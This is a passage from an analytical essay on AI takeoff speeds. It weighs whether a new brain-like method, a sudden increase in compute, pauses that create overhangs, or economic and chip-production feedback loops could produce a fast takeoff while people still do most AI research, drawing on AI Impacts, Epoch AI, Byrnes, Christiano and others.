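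Byrnes explains the difference with a formula from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. In AI 2027, recalcitrance rises a lot, but automation increases optimization power even faster. Byrnes expects a new method to make recalcitrance low for a while, so that a normal amount of optimization power is enough for a fast takeoff.

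### The older debate

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated a similar scenario on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a small team could build a system that would quickly improve itself until it far surpassed humanity. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements, which firms would trade and copy, so that no single project would get far ahead.

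Yudkowsky developed his side in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which examines how much an AI system would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself. In Byrnes's summary, one of its arguments is that human brains are very inefficient and human institutions are worse, so AI would be far better than people at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems improving themselves.

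Yudkowsky's scenario therefore combines a fast takeoff with heavily automated research, even though a small human team starts it. Byrnes's scenario also has a small team and a fast takeoff, but he thinks self-improvement is unnecessary. In his view, an AI system that is excellent at AI research would already be excellent at almost everything else, so the critical part of the takeoff would be over. Self-improvement would only shorten an already short period.

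### Would a weaker version come first?

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that slow takeoff is more likely because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody would therefore build a slightly worse version of powerful AI first, and that version would already transform the world.

Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would be dramatic. A takeoff that is slow by his definition could also be fast in the sense used here, if weaker AI doubled the economy over four years and AI then went from human ability to far beyond it in one year.

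His argument also applies to research automation. If AI systems slightly worse than the best could do most AI research, companies would use them for it. AI would then already be doing much of the research by the time far superhuman AI arrived, so a fast takeoff with little automation would be very unlikely.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1* applies the argument to brain-like AI, suggesting that to match top experts, an early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Another commenter estimates a lifetime's compute at roughly 3 × 10^23 calculations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025, so the early version would cost about $200 million to train. A leading AI company could afford this, but a small group in a basement could not. The first commenter expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone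 could train superhuman AI on a gaming card.

The length of the second stage depends on how quickly researchers could make the method more efficient. If algorithms improved threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for current methods, a 1,000-fold gain would take more than six years. Byrnes expects much faster progress. He says he can't think of a bottleneck that would let a method do impressive things but keep it from becoming superhuman even after hundreds of person-years of work. He also thinks that once people understood the brain in outline, about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers would help them fill in the details. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that the long series of efficiency gains in LLMs came from their reliance on data and compute, and that brain-like AI would not need a similar series.

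The commenter's best counterexample is the LLM. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern one, but researchers needed years to get from that core to current systems, so a simple idea can take a long time to work well. Developers could also make an early brain-like system useful sooner, and the jump in capability less sudden, by combining it with an LLM or training it on human examples.

The AlphaZero comparison supports Byrnes's argument less than it seems to. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a related program, went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human Go player to above the best in about 25 hours. But the commenter estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute, and notes that the field took many years to cross the human range in chess and Go. A 300-fold increase in compute would still be easy to obtain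 if the new method ran on a gaming card, but it could take years if the method first worked only on a huge cluster.

The human brain is also weaker evidence for a sudden jump than it first appears. A comment in the forum discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* says that simple, powerful changes to chimps very likely existed, since humans evolved. For AI, it matters whether developers would overlook equally simple and powerful changes. Evolution selects for reproduction, not for the ability to build up a culture, so it could easily have left that ability undeveloped. AI companies deliberately search for more capable systems and would be less likely to miss a simple improvement.

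Even so, a slightly worse version can be almost useless. An aeroplane with only 90% of the range needed to cross the Atlantic can't take passengers across it. Whether weaker versions smooth out progress depends on how useful they are, which has varied greatly between past technologies.

### How often technology jumps

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in other technologies to find out how likely one is in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as bridge spans, ship sizes and chess programs. For each new record, researchers extended the previous trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many years early the record had come. Suppose a record of 600 units had been growing by two units a year, and five years later a new invention reached 800. The old trend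 would have taken 100 years to reach 800, so the new record came 95 years early.

AI Impacts counted jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and called those of at least 100 years large. It found 88 jumps, 39 of them large. Many occurred in trends so noisy or sparse that the size of the jump means little. Only 14 large jumps clearly broke with a well-established trend, and ten events caused them. The table includes some of these, along with two AI trends.

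| Trend | Event | Years ahead of the trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per weight of explosive | First nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 |
| Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | First telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 |
| Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | First non-stop flight, 1919 | 351 |
| Highest temperature of a superconductor | A new ceramic material, 1987 | 140 |
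| Errors in image recognition | AlexNet, a neural network, 2012 | Less than 10 |
| Strength of chess programs | Best program each year, 1984–2018 | Never more than 10 |

Twelve of the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied (32%) had at least one large, clear jump. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share among technologies in general is probably lower. On average, each trend had one such jump per thousand years, but that average includes many centuries of slow progress with poor data. Most of the jumps came after 1800.

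People made all of these jumps without any automated research, so a technology can leap ahead even when its researchers work at an ordinary pace. The transatlantic flight also shows that progress can jump even when weaker versions of a technology come first. As Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history*, aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could cross the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The first one to cross was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger ships, so the speed of ocean crossings jumped even though aeroplanes had improved steadily. A new AI method could likewise improve for years on toy problems without affecting the Epoch Capabilities Index, and then suddenly overtake LLMs.

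The nuclear example supports only part of Byrnes's case. He mentions chain reactions as a possible example of a breakthrough that could have come years earlier, and Grace notes that by the time people recognised nuclear weapons were possible, they were already worth a huge development effort. But the remaining work was not easy. The result was sudden because governments spent an enormous amount on the Manhattan Project, about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

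Grace also found that jumps were much more common in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, which had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. A feature can jump when somebody pursues it at the expense of everything else. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but never filled its cargo holds. AI capability is closer to the overall performance of an industry that already spends heavily to improve it, so a jump is less likely.

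However, a fast takeoff might not need a jump as large as those in the table. If far superhuman AI were ten years away at the recent pace of progress, a ten-year jump would be enough.

### Reasoning models

Grace found that a trend's rate of progress often changes when the trend jumps. Of 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, 14 had a jump at the same time. After the new superconductor of 1987, for example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. AI had a smaller change of this kind in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which are LLMs that work through a problem at length before answering.

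According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports an increase from about 8 points a year to about 15. METR's time horizon also grew 40% faster from October 2024. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning caused the speedup. It later found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

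Reasoning models explain the size of the acceleration better than its timing. Epoch AI estimates that the acceleration began in April 2024, but OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, until September. The first two records after April were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both in May. Neither is a reasoning model, and Epoch AI's ranges for their scores are so wide that they may not have been records. A commenter in the online discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the faster growth of METR's horizons to February or March 2024 and points out that several models without reasoning are on the faster trend. Epoch AI adds that companies also began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute around this time, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one change.

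Automated research is unlikely to have caused the acceleration. Even in January 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code. In a forum comment, Popst estimates that the acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools sped up researchers' work. Human researchers had found a method that roughly doubled the pace of progress.

But the change was far too small to be a takeoff. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3 in May 2024, and OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December. At 8 points a year, that improvement would have taken 15 months, but it took seven. By AI Impacts' method, o1 was eight months ahead of the trend, while the smallest jump in the survey was ten years ahead. Progress then continued at a faster but steady pace. Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers.

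Reasoning models also followed the pattern Christiano predicted, with the first version barely better than the old method and later versions improving step by step. In September 2024, o1-preview scored 135.2, about one point above the 134.1 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored a month later without reasoning. The full o1 came in December, and o3 reached 146.8 the following April.

Even the faster pace may not last. Popst suggests that companies were scaling up a method they had barely used before, which is cheap at first but soon becomes expensive. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* similarly argues that if reinforcement learning is behind the recent growth in METR's measure, companies can probably keep scaling it up at this pace for little more than another year. As *General capability* points out, the index's intervals also depend on modelling assumptions, like those of IQ scores, so ten points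 may not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

This example is good evidence that people can speed up AI progress without automated research, but little evidence that a new method would bring a sudden takeoff. A method as different from LLMs as the one Byrnes expects might behave differently, but nobody has built one to compare.

### Automation before and during a takeoff

In Byrnes's scenario, the level of research automation depends on when we measure it. Suppose ten people spend 15 months on a new method, until they have a system that does research better than they do. They then run 1,000 copies of it, which take over all the research and make AI far superhuman in three months.

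This takeoff could count as having no automation or almost full automation, depending on how AI's share of the research is measured. The share is zero before the copies start work. AI does the research for 17% of the full 18 months. But it does 95% of the labour, because the copies contribute 3,000 months of work and the people contribute 150.

This problem is hard to avoid because takeoff, by definition, starts when AI reaches roughly human ability, and a system with human ability in every field can do AI research. People could still do most of the research during takeoff if they kept the system away from it, which Byrnes considers conceivable, or if one training run took AI past human ability before anyone could use it for research. Otherwise, AI research would be highly automated during almost any takeoff.

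A better test of whether automation caused the speed is how long takeoff would have taken if people had kept doing the research. If the ten people could have finished the work in six months instead of three, the new method made takeoff fast and automation only helped. If they would have needed 20 years, automation was essential, even though AI had done none of the research before the jump. Byrnes describes the first case when he claims that only 0 to 30 person-years of work would remain.

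People who want a warning care about the level of automation before the jump. In this example, AI would do none of the research on the new method until the powerful system already existed. Public opinion might give no warning either. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that, in a sudden takeoff, the conventional wisdom just before transformative AI arrived could still be that it was thirty years away.

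### Who could still find such a method?

At Anthropic, AI now leads about a quarter of the research and helps with most of the rest. If the company discovered a new method tomorrow, more than a little of its research would already be automated, but people might still have supplied the crucial idea. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude rarely improved on researchers' good decisions about what to try next, and choosing a new direction is the part of research that matters most for finding a new method. Byrnes expects LLMs to help with the discovery the way earlier software and search engines helped researchers, without becoming researchers themselves.

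A jump with little automation would more naturally come from a small outside team. Byrnes thinks progress towards brain-like AI depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results openly. If he is right about compute, these researchers don't need large clusters. Training with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute would cost about $13,000 at the 2025 prices in the comment above. Outside researchers can also use coding agents, but some barely use them. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, recorded in early 2026, Byrnes said he hadn't yet installed one and used LLMs only for small scripts.

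A small team that published early results would have trouble keeping its lead. A large company with 10,000 AI systems, each able to do a human researcher's work, could supply 30 person-years of labour in about a day, though it would still have to wait for experiments and training runs. In that case, people would have made the breakthrough, but AI would do most of the remaining work. Automation would stay low only if the team kept the method secret or finished before the large companies noticed it.

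How much the new method differs from LLMs also affects who is likely to find it. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from 2026, lists the main discoveries that led to current LLMs, including modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained with human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. It argues that more advanced AI will very likely still use neural networks, and probably deep learning. If the next method is as close to LLMs as reasoning was, the companies that build LLMs are the most likely to find it, and their research is already partly automated.

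Researchers who know the alternatives disagree about how far LLMs are from the brain. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter who has worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, suspects that the cortex does roughly the same kind of thing as an LLM, and expects future AI to be an LLM with extra parts, not a completely new design. Another commenter quotes the researcher Beren Millidge as writing that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same commenter points out that several rivals to the transformer, such as RWKV and Mamba, match its performance without clearly surpassing it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. A third replies that these designs may all share a limitation of the general approach, in which case a more radical change could still help.

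In 2026, Byrnes still expected a new method but had changed how he described the limits of LLMs. He had previously said they would plateau, but in the interview he called that the wrong word, because LLMs would keep improving in some ways without ever matching the brain in others. He said he had never made a strong prediction about how far they would get, but admitted that their current abilities would have surprised him. He still thought they struggled more the further a task was from their training data.

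In the discussion of the interview, Byrnes gave a more specific reason to doubt that LLMs could create new knowledge without people. An LLM could think about a problem, write down its conclusions and then train on them. Byrnes expects that it would also train on its mistaken conclusions, which would lead to more errors and make it less capable over time. A commenter replied that this might not happen if the AI system ran experiments to check its conclusions before training on them. AI companies are well placed to test this because their agents already run such experiments. Byrnes agrees that the answer should come soon.

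Byrnes guesses that the new method is 5 to 25 years away. If LLMs can fully automate AI research within a few years, they will probably find the method first, and research will already be heavily automated when the jump happens. A jump with little automation therefore requires that people find the method sooner than Byrnes expects or that LLMs hit a lasting limit. If LLMs do hit such a limit, one commenter sees no strong reason to expect a much better method within the next 5 or 10 years, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core algorithm. Another replies that researchers can now afford many experiments that each use as much compute as a human brain does in a lifetime, so a discovery is more likely than before. But the second commenter doesn't think cheap compute and growing investment in AI research alone justify putting the chance of human-level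 AI within ten years above about 25%.

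## Could a sudden increase in computing power bring a fast takeoff with little automated research?

Larger training runs have reliably produced more capable AI, so a sudden increase in compute might bring a fast takeoff while people still do almost all the research. Developers can buy more compute without waiting for an insight that may never come, as they would have to for a new method.

This could happen in three ways. A government or company could launch a crash programme and build far more compute than the trend would deliver. Developers could start using a compute overhang (a stock of computing power much larger than existing methods use) all at once, after a discovery or at the end of a pause in training. Or AI could earn money that pays for more compute, which produces better AI that earns even more.

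### How far more compute goes

Across existing models, according to Cunningham and colleagues, the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute:

gain in points = 6.5 × ln(factor by which training compute increases)

The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so a model trained with 100 times as much compute would score about 30 points higher. The best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so a 30-point gain is about two years of progress. It is also nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

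| Increase in training compute | Gain in index points | Equivalent progress at the recent pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 15 | 1 year |
| 100 times | 30 | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 45 | 3 years |
| 10 billion times | 150 | 10 years |

The estimate assumes that the slope holds for models far larger than any in the data, though it has stayed roughly constant over many orders of magnitude so far. The estimate also assumes that developers can find enough training data, which under the Chinchilla rule means about ten times as much for 100 times the compute. But the gain could be more than 30 points if some existing algorithms work better at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

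Training compute already grows four- to fivefold a year, which accounts for about 10 of the 15 points gained a year. A hundredfold jump would deliver about three years of that compute growth at once. If a company made this jump and then bought no more chips, its score would rise by 30 points immediately and then by about 5 points a year from better algorithms alone. A rival that kept to the old trend would catch up after three years. A second hundredfold jump would require 10,000 times the company's original compute, and a third would require a million times.

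Whether a single jump in computing power is enough for a fast takeoff depends on the size of the gap between human-level and far superhuman AI. If closing that gap would take two years at the recent pace of progress, one training run of a few months could close it, but if it would take ten years, no conceivable purchase of chips would be enough.

### A national project

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate what such a programme could achieve. They assume that the government pools the private sector's chips and that spending reaches $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy as NASA's budget at the peak of the Apollo programme.

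They calculate that the project could have the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. Using them for 100 days would provide about 3 × 10^29 calculations, while a separate estimate based on the budget gives 1.2 × 10^29. Their overall estimate is a training run of about 2 × 10^29 calculations, 500 times as many as for Grok 3, the largest model at the time, and about 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4.

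Most of the 500-fold increase would happen anyway. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would rise 32-fold in the two and a half years to the end of 2027. The project would exceed that trend by a factor of about 16, which is why Berg and Ho describe it as two years ahead of schedule. By the formula above, a factor of 16 corresponds to 18 index points, or a little over one year of overall progress. Averaged over the whole period, that would make AI progress about 1.5 times as fast.

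The project's budget no longer looks exceptional either. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* cites a CNBC report from April 2026 that put the big technology companies' capital spending in 2027 at over $1 trillion, more than four times what Berg and Ho assumed. The companies split this money between rival projects and use many of the chips to serve customers, so a government could still create a jump by pooling their compute. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would multiply the compute available to the largest project by four or five. That would add about 10 points, or eight months of progress, and it is the most sudden option because it requires no construction.

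Expanding computing power further requires new construction, which money does less to speed up. Berg and Ho's 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. They note that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build, but think the government could use emergency powers to take over capacity that is already planned. For example, developers expected to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027. The Carnegie Endowment report supports their focus on power. It finds that how long a data centre waits for electricity matters more than energy prices or tax incentives, and that projects are held up in queues for permits and grid connections.

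Data centres can go up quickly. xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would have been impressive for a similar project. Chip supply is harder to expand. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, almost all of which comes from three manufacturers, and new chip and memory factories take years to build. A government that suddenly tried to buy far more chips than the industry planned to make would at first mostly raise their price. Berg and Ho acknowledge this effect but leave it out of their estimate. They also point out that a war over Taiwan, which might prompt a national project, could cut off much of the chip supply.

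Local opposition has grown since their estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. Such opposition slows ordinary growth more than it would slow a crash programme, because a government that treated AI as a national emergency could override local objections. The US government forced homeowners to move for the original Manhattan Project.

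Even with the hardware in place, developers would need time for smaller test runs before the largest one. Berg and Ho suggest that GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected partly because of such runs. Including them would make a crash programme less sudden, but skipping them might waste its largest run. The programme could still bring a fast takeoff, but only if far superhuman AI were already close.

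### Compute that waits for better software

An overhang avoids construction delays because the hardware already exists. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anyone develops the software for them. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) describes how people could then copy human-level AI across the existing computers until the copies outnumbered humans, with each copy thinking perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than a person.

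The argument goes back to a forecast by several AI researchers, which *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) summarises. The researchers predicted that processors more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within a few decades and that software with human-level abilities would follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics replied that people could have good hardware and still not know how to write the software.

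Sandberg (2010) argues in *Why early singularities are softer* that the speed of a takeoff depends on whether hardware or software is the main obstacle. If it is hardware, somebody will build human-level AI as soon as computers are barely good enough. The first system will use nearly all the compute its developers can afford, so they can't run many copies, and further progress can be no faster than hardware growth. If the main obstacle is software, hardware will keep improving for years after it has become good enough. Once someone finds the missing idea, developers can immediately run many copies, or much larger and faster versions. Sandberg concludes that an early takeoff would probably be gradual and a late one sudden, and that it is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and gradual.

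Sandberg favoured the view that software was the obstacle. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of computer scientists had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved comparably. He thought some ideas take time, so 10,000 researchers working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 working for ten.

Bostrom used similar reasoning in *Superintelligence* in 2014. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the book, he thought hardware could be one of the easiest ways to improve a human-level system, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. In discussing policy, he also expected faster hardware progress to leave a larger overhang and so cause a faster intelligence explosion, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a guide to a later chapter.

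A participant in the first reading group objected that if more cheap hardware made AI better, a project on its way to human-level AI would have bought a lot of it long before. Another participant replied that the right algorithm might be so different from earlier ones that it doesn't work at all until it suddenly does, but conceded that the overhang would then no longer explain the jump. The jump would come from the new algorithm, and the spare hardware would only make the algorithm's effects larger.

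The history of large language models supports the objection. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while Berg and Ho assume that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year. The rest of the growth came mostly from higher spending, so developers have steadily used up whatever spare capacity existed in 2010. Sandberg expected a gradual takeoff in this situation.

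AI companies still have some room to increase training compute suddenly. Final training runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so a company that stopped its experiments and put all its R&D compute into one run could train a model with up to ten times as much compute. That would bring one year of progress, but the company would give up research for later models.

The overhang for running AI is much larger. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to run an automated workforce of about 20 million, so a system good enough to do research could have millions of copies within days. But these copies, like those in Sandberg's scenario, would do the research themselves. This kind of overhang could therefore explain a sudden rise in research automation, but not a fast takeoff without that automation.

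The exception is a new method that needs very little compute. Byrnes guesses that brain-like AI would need a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. A company with enough compute to train Grok 3 would then have about 20,000 times as much as it needed, and might reach far superhuman ability just by training a larger version. Nobody knows how much the extra compute would help, because the slope of 6.5 comes from existing methods.

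### Do pauses create an overhang?

A pause in training could create an overhang, on purpose or by accident. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* illustrates the concern using a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so when it ended, developers could immediately train models with far more compute than before. Capabilities would then rise very quickly, or even jump, until they returned to their previous trend.

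*AI pause will likely backfire* treats this as a strong reason not to pause. It argues that almost all the risk of catastrophically misaligned AI comes from fast takeoffs, which leave developers much less time to evaluate a system, work out how to improve it and intervene.

A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* calculates that if each of three new generations of chips is four times as good as the last, a billion dollars will buy 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause. The table compares the rebound under this and other assumptions, using the same slope as before. Without a pause, the score would have risen by 45 points in those three years.

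| What happens during a three-year pause | Compute for the first new training run | Gain in index points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute per dollar improves by 30% a year and budgets stay flat | 2.2 times | 5 |
| The run grows with the world's stock of AI chips, at 3.3-fold a year | 36 times | 23 |
| Three generations of chips, each four times as good as the last | 64 times | 27 |
| Training compute returns fully to its old trend of 4.5-fold a year | 91 times | 29 |

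The size of the rebound therefore depends mostly on whether companies keep buying chips during the pause, because better chips alone add little to it. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 3.3-fold figure for the recent growth of the world's AI chips. Companies could keep up much of that growth if they were still allowed to sell access to existing models.

Even a full return to the old compute trend recovers only 29 of the 45 points. The other 16 would require better algorithms, which researchers could develop only if the pause still allowed that research. The commenter expects that it would, because a real pause would probably cap the largest training runs and leave other research unrestricted.

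*Cruxes for overhang* uses two simple models to explain the disagreement. In the first, an underlying curve keeps rising during the pause, and companies catch up with it afterwards. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate, so the pause delays everything by its own length. The post places the truth between the two. Steps that must be done in order favour the second model, since a company that hasn't trained a larger AI model for three years may need several intermediate runs before it can safely use 64 times as much compute.

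*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* finds none. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because societies rarely stop developing a technology while its most important input keeps getting cheaper. But it still puts the burden of proof on those who expect a full catch-up.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects to the policy conclusion. A pause directly delays dangerous AI, and the rebound is a side effect of that delay. A side effect can outweigh the direct effect, but people should show that it does instead of assuming it. The table supports this objection, since no row shows AI ending up ahead of where it would have been without the pause. The rebound could still make takeoff faster. If it begins just as AI reaches roughly human ability, 27 points of progress that would have taken nearly two years could arrive in one training run, with people still doing the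 research.

In 2026, the leading companies paused some of their training, but only briefly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. At 3.3-fold a year, the world's stock of AI chips grows by less than 5% in two weeks. That growth is equivalent to about 0.3 index points, so pauses of this length don't create a detectable overhang.

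Some current proposals would last much longer. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute and cap the share for AI capabilities research, moving the rest to customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and they want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable.

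This proposal would leave the chips running but easy to redirect. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research. If it cut that share to 15% and the cap later ended, it could more than quadruple its research compute overnight. If used for training, that increase would add about 9 points, or seven or eight months of progress. Selling more AI to customers would also bring in money for more chips, so the overhang would keep growing unless the agreement also limited chip purchases.

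ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* applies the logarithmic relationship between compute and capability to a cut in compute. It argues that American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than people expect, because each step up in capability needs several times as much compute. If that is right, they would also gain less than people expect when they got the compute back. Anyone who claims that a cut would hardly slow AI but that restoring the compute would cause an explosion has to explain why the effects would differ so much.

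Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written the day before that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable". The overhang is a bigger problem for Lifland's plan than for a two-week pause, since five years of growth at 3.3-fold a year would multiply the stock of chips by nearly 400. In 2010, Sandberg mentioned slowing chip progress as well as one remedy, though he wondered who would want to do that.

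### When AI pays for its own compute

Crash programmes and overhangs each produce one jump, but a feedback loop between AI and economic output could keep adding compute. In the loop Cunningham and colleagues describe, more capable AI raises output, which can mean a country's GDP or one company's revenue. Some of the extra output pays for more training compute, which makes AI more capable. No step requires better algorithms, so in principle the loop could speed up AI progress without any automated research.

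The loop accelerates on its own if the product of two elasticities, that of output to capabilities and that of capabilities to training compute, is above 1. With a slope of 6.5, reaching that threshold would require each index point to raise an AI company's revenue by a little over 15%. If the index rises 15 points a year, revenue would have to grow about tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic a notable exception. If better AI caused all of that growth, the product is about 0.48, roughly half of that threshold.

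Other feedback loops can make up the difference because their strengths add together. Revenue also buys compute for experiments that improve algorithms, and better AI does more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues leave the combined estimate to future work, but their condition can be used to make a rough one. The table is based on the assumptions that the return to research is 1 and that labour and compute count equally in research.

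| Loop | Assumption | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue buys training compute | Revenue grows threefold a year | 0.48 |
| Revenue buys compute for experiments | The same, with compute as half of research effort | 0.24 |
| Better AI does more of the research | 9% more research effort per index point | 0.56 |

If people do all the research, the total is 0.72 and progress doesn't sustain its own acceleration. Adding AI's effect on research raises the total to about 1.3. But the 9% is probably too high, and halving it lowers the total to 1.0. Revenue also grows because more people adopt existing models, which lowers the first two numbers. The inputs are too uncertain to tell whether the total is above 1, but they suggest that money alone isn't enough to sustain the acceleration and that automated research could make the difference.

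The loop is also slow, since companies have to earn or raise the money, order the chips and wait for buildings and power. Investors now pay for most of the compute, so it can grow faster than revenue as long as they expect large profits. Cunningham and colleagues cite forthcoming work by their co-author Basil Halperin on what happens when this ends and AI companies "run out of GDP". If capital spending tripled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $27 trillion in 2030, nearly the size of the American economy today. Long before then, growth in compute would have to fall towards the rate at which chips improve. If compute grew 30% a year, it would add less than 2 index points a year instead of 10.

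People sometimes argue that compute makes an intelligence explosion more likely simply because it is growing exponentially. This confuses growth with acceleration. Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency A times training compute T, so their proportional growth rates add:

growth rate of effective compute = growth rate of A + growth rate of T

If T grows 4.5-fold every year, its growth rate is constant. That constant raises the total growth rate, but the total can't rise over time unless the growth rate of A or T increases. More chips also allow more experiments and so better algorithms, but ideas get harder to find, and in the economists' formula for innovation, research inputs that grow at a steady rate sustain only a steady rate of improvement.

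Steady growth can still make takeoff short in calendar time. If training compute grew 20-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, the index would rise by about 25 points a year without accelerating. For compute to drive a fast takeoff, such a rate would only have to last until AI is far beyond human ability, but it would be difficult to find enough chips to sustain it.

### AI that designs and builds chips

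Compute could grow faster if AI helped to make computers. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe two feedback loops that could cause this in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research at companies that design chips (such as Nvidia), manufacture them (such as TSMC) and build the machines that TSMC uses (such as ASML). Better chips make it possible to train better AI, which designs even better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality.

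| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room for growth in effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Training new models (months) | about 50% | about 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making new chips (many months) | about 65% | about 10^6 |
| Chip production | Building new factories (years) | about 80% | about 10^5 |

The odds assume that the work is fully automated and that regulation or conflict doesn't interfere. Davidson and colleagues call their numbers very rough. For chip technology, they rely on the historical record, in which each doubling of total research inputs produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. For chip production, they reason that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. If the robots also improve their own design, output more than doubles whenever inputs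 double.

The loops that are most likely to accelerate are therefore also the slowest. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that replacing the existing stock of chips would take about a year. Even if robots doubled the world's AI chips every year, that would be slower than the current growth of 3.3-fold a year. The current growth comes from investors moving money into AI from the rest of the economy. The hardware loops would have to speed up a great deal before they made compute grow faster than it does now.

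Increases in computing power could become very fast in the long run. Davidson and colleagues point out that a population of fruit flies, including their brains, can double in about a day, so physics doesn't seem to require that making computers take years. Energy would eventually limit growth. They estimate that chip technology could improve about a millionfold before reaching a basic limit on the energy that ordinary computing needs, and that production could grow 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth, or another billionfold with all the energy of the sun. At the slope used above, a millionfold increase corresponds to 90 index points, or six years of progress at the recent pace.

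Chip production is the best candidate for a fast takeoff with little automated research, because robots could build factories while people still designed the AI. Davidson and colleagues think chip production is unlikely to be automated before software research. Software research is entirely virtual, AI companies can generate their own data about it, and its short research cycles give them a strong reason to automate it first. Chip research often relies on knowledge that experts pass on in person, and its experiments take place in the physical world. Robots would also need to become good at work that has so far been difficult for them.

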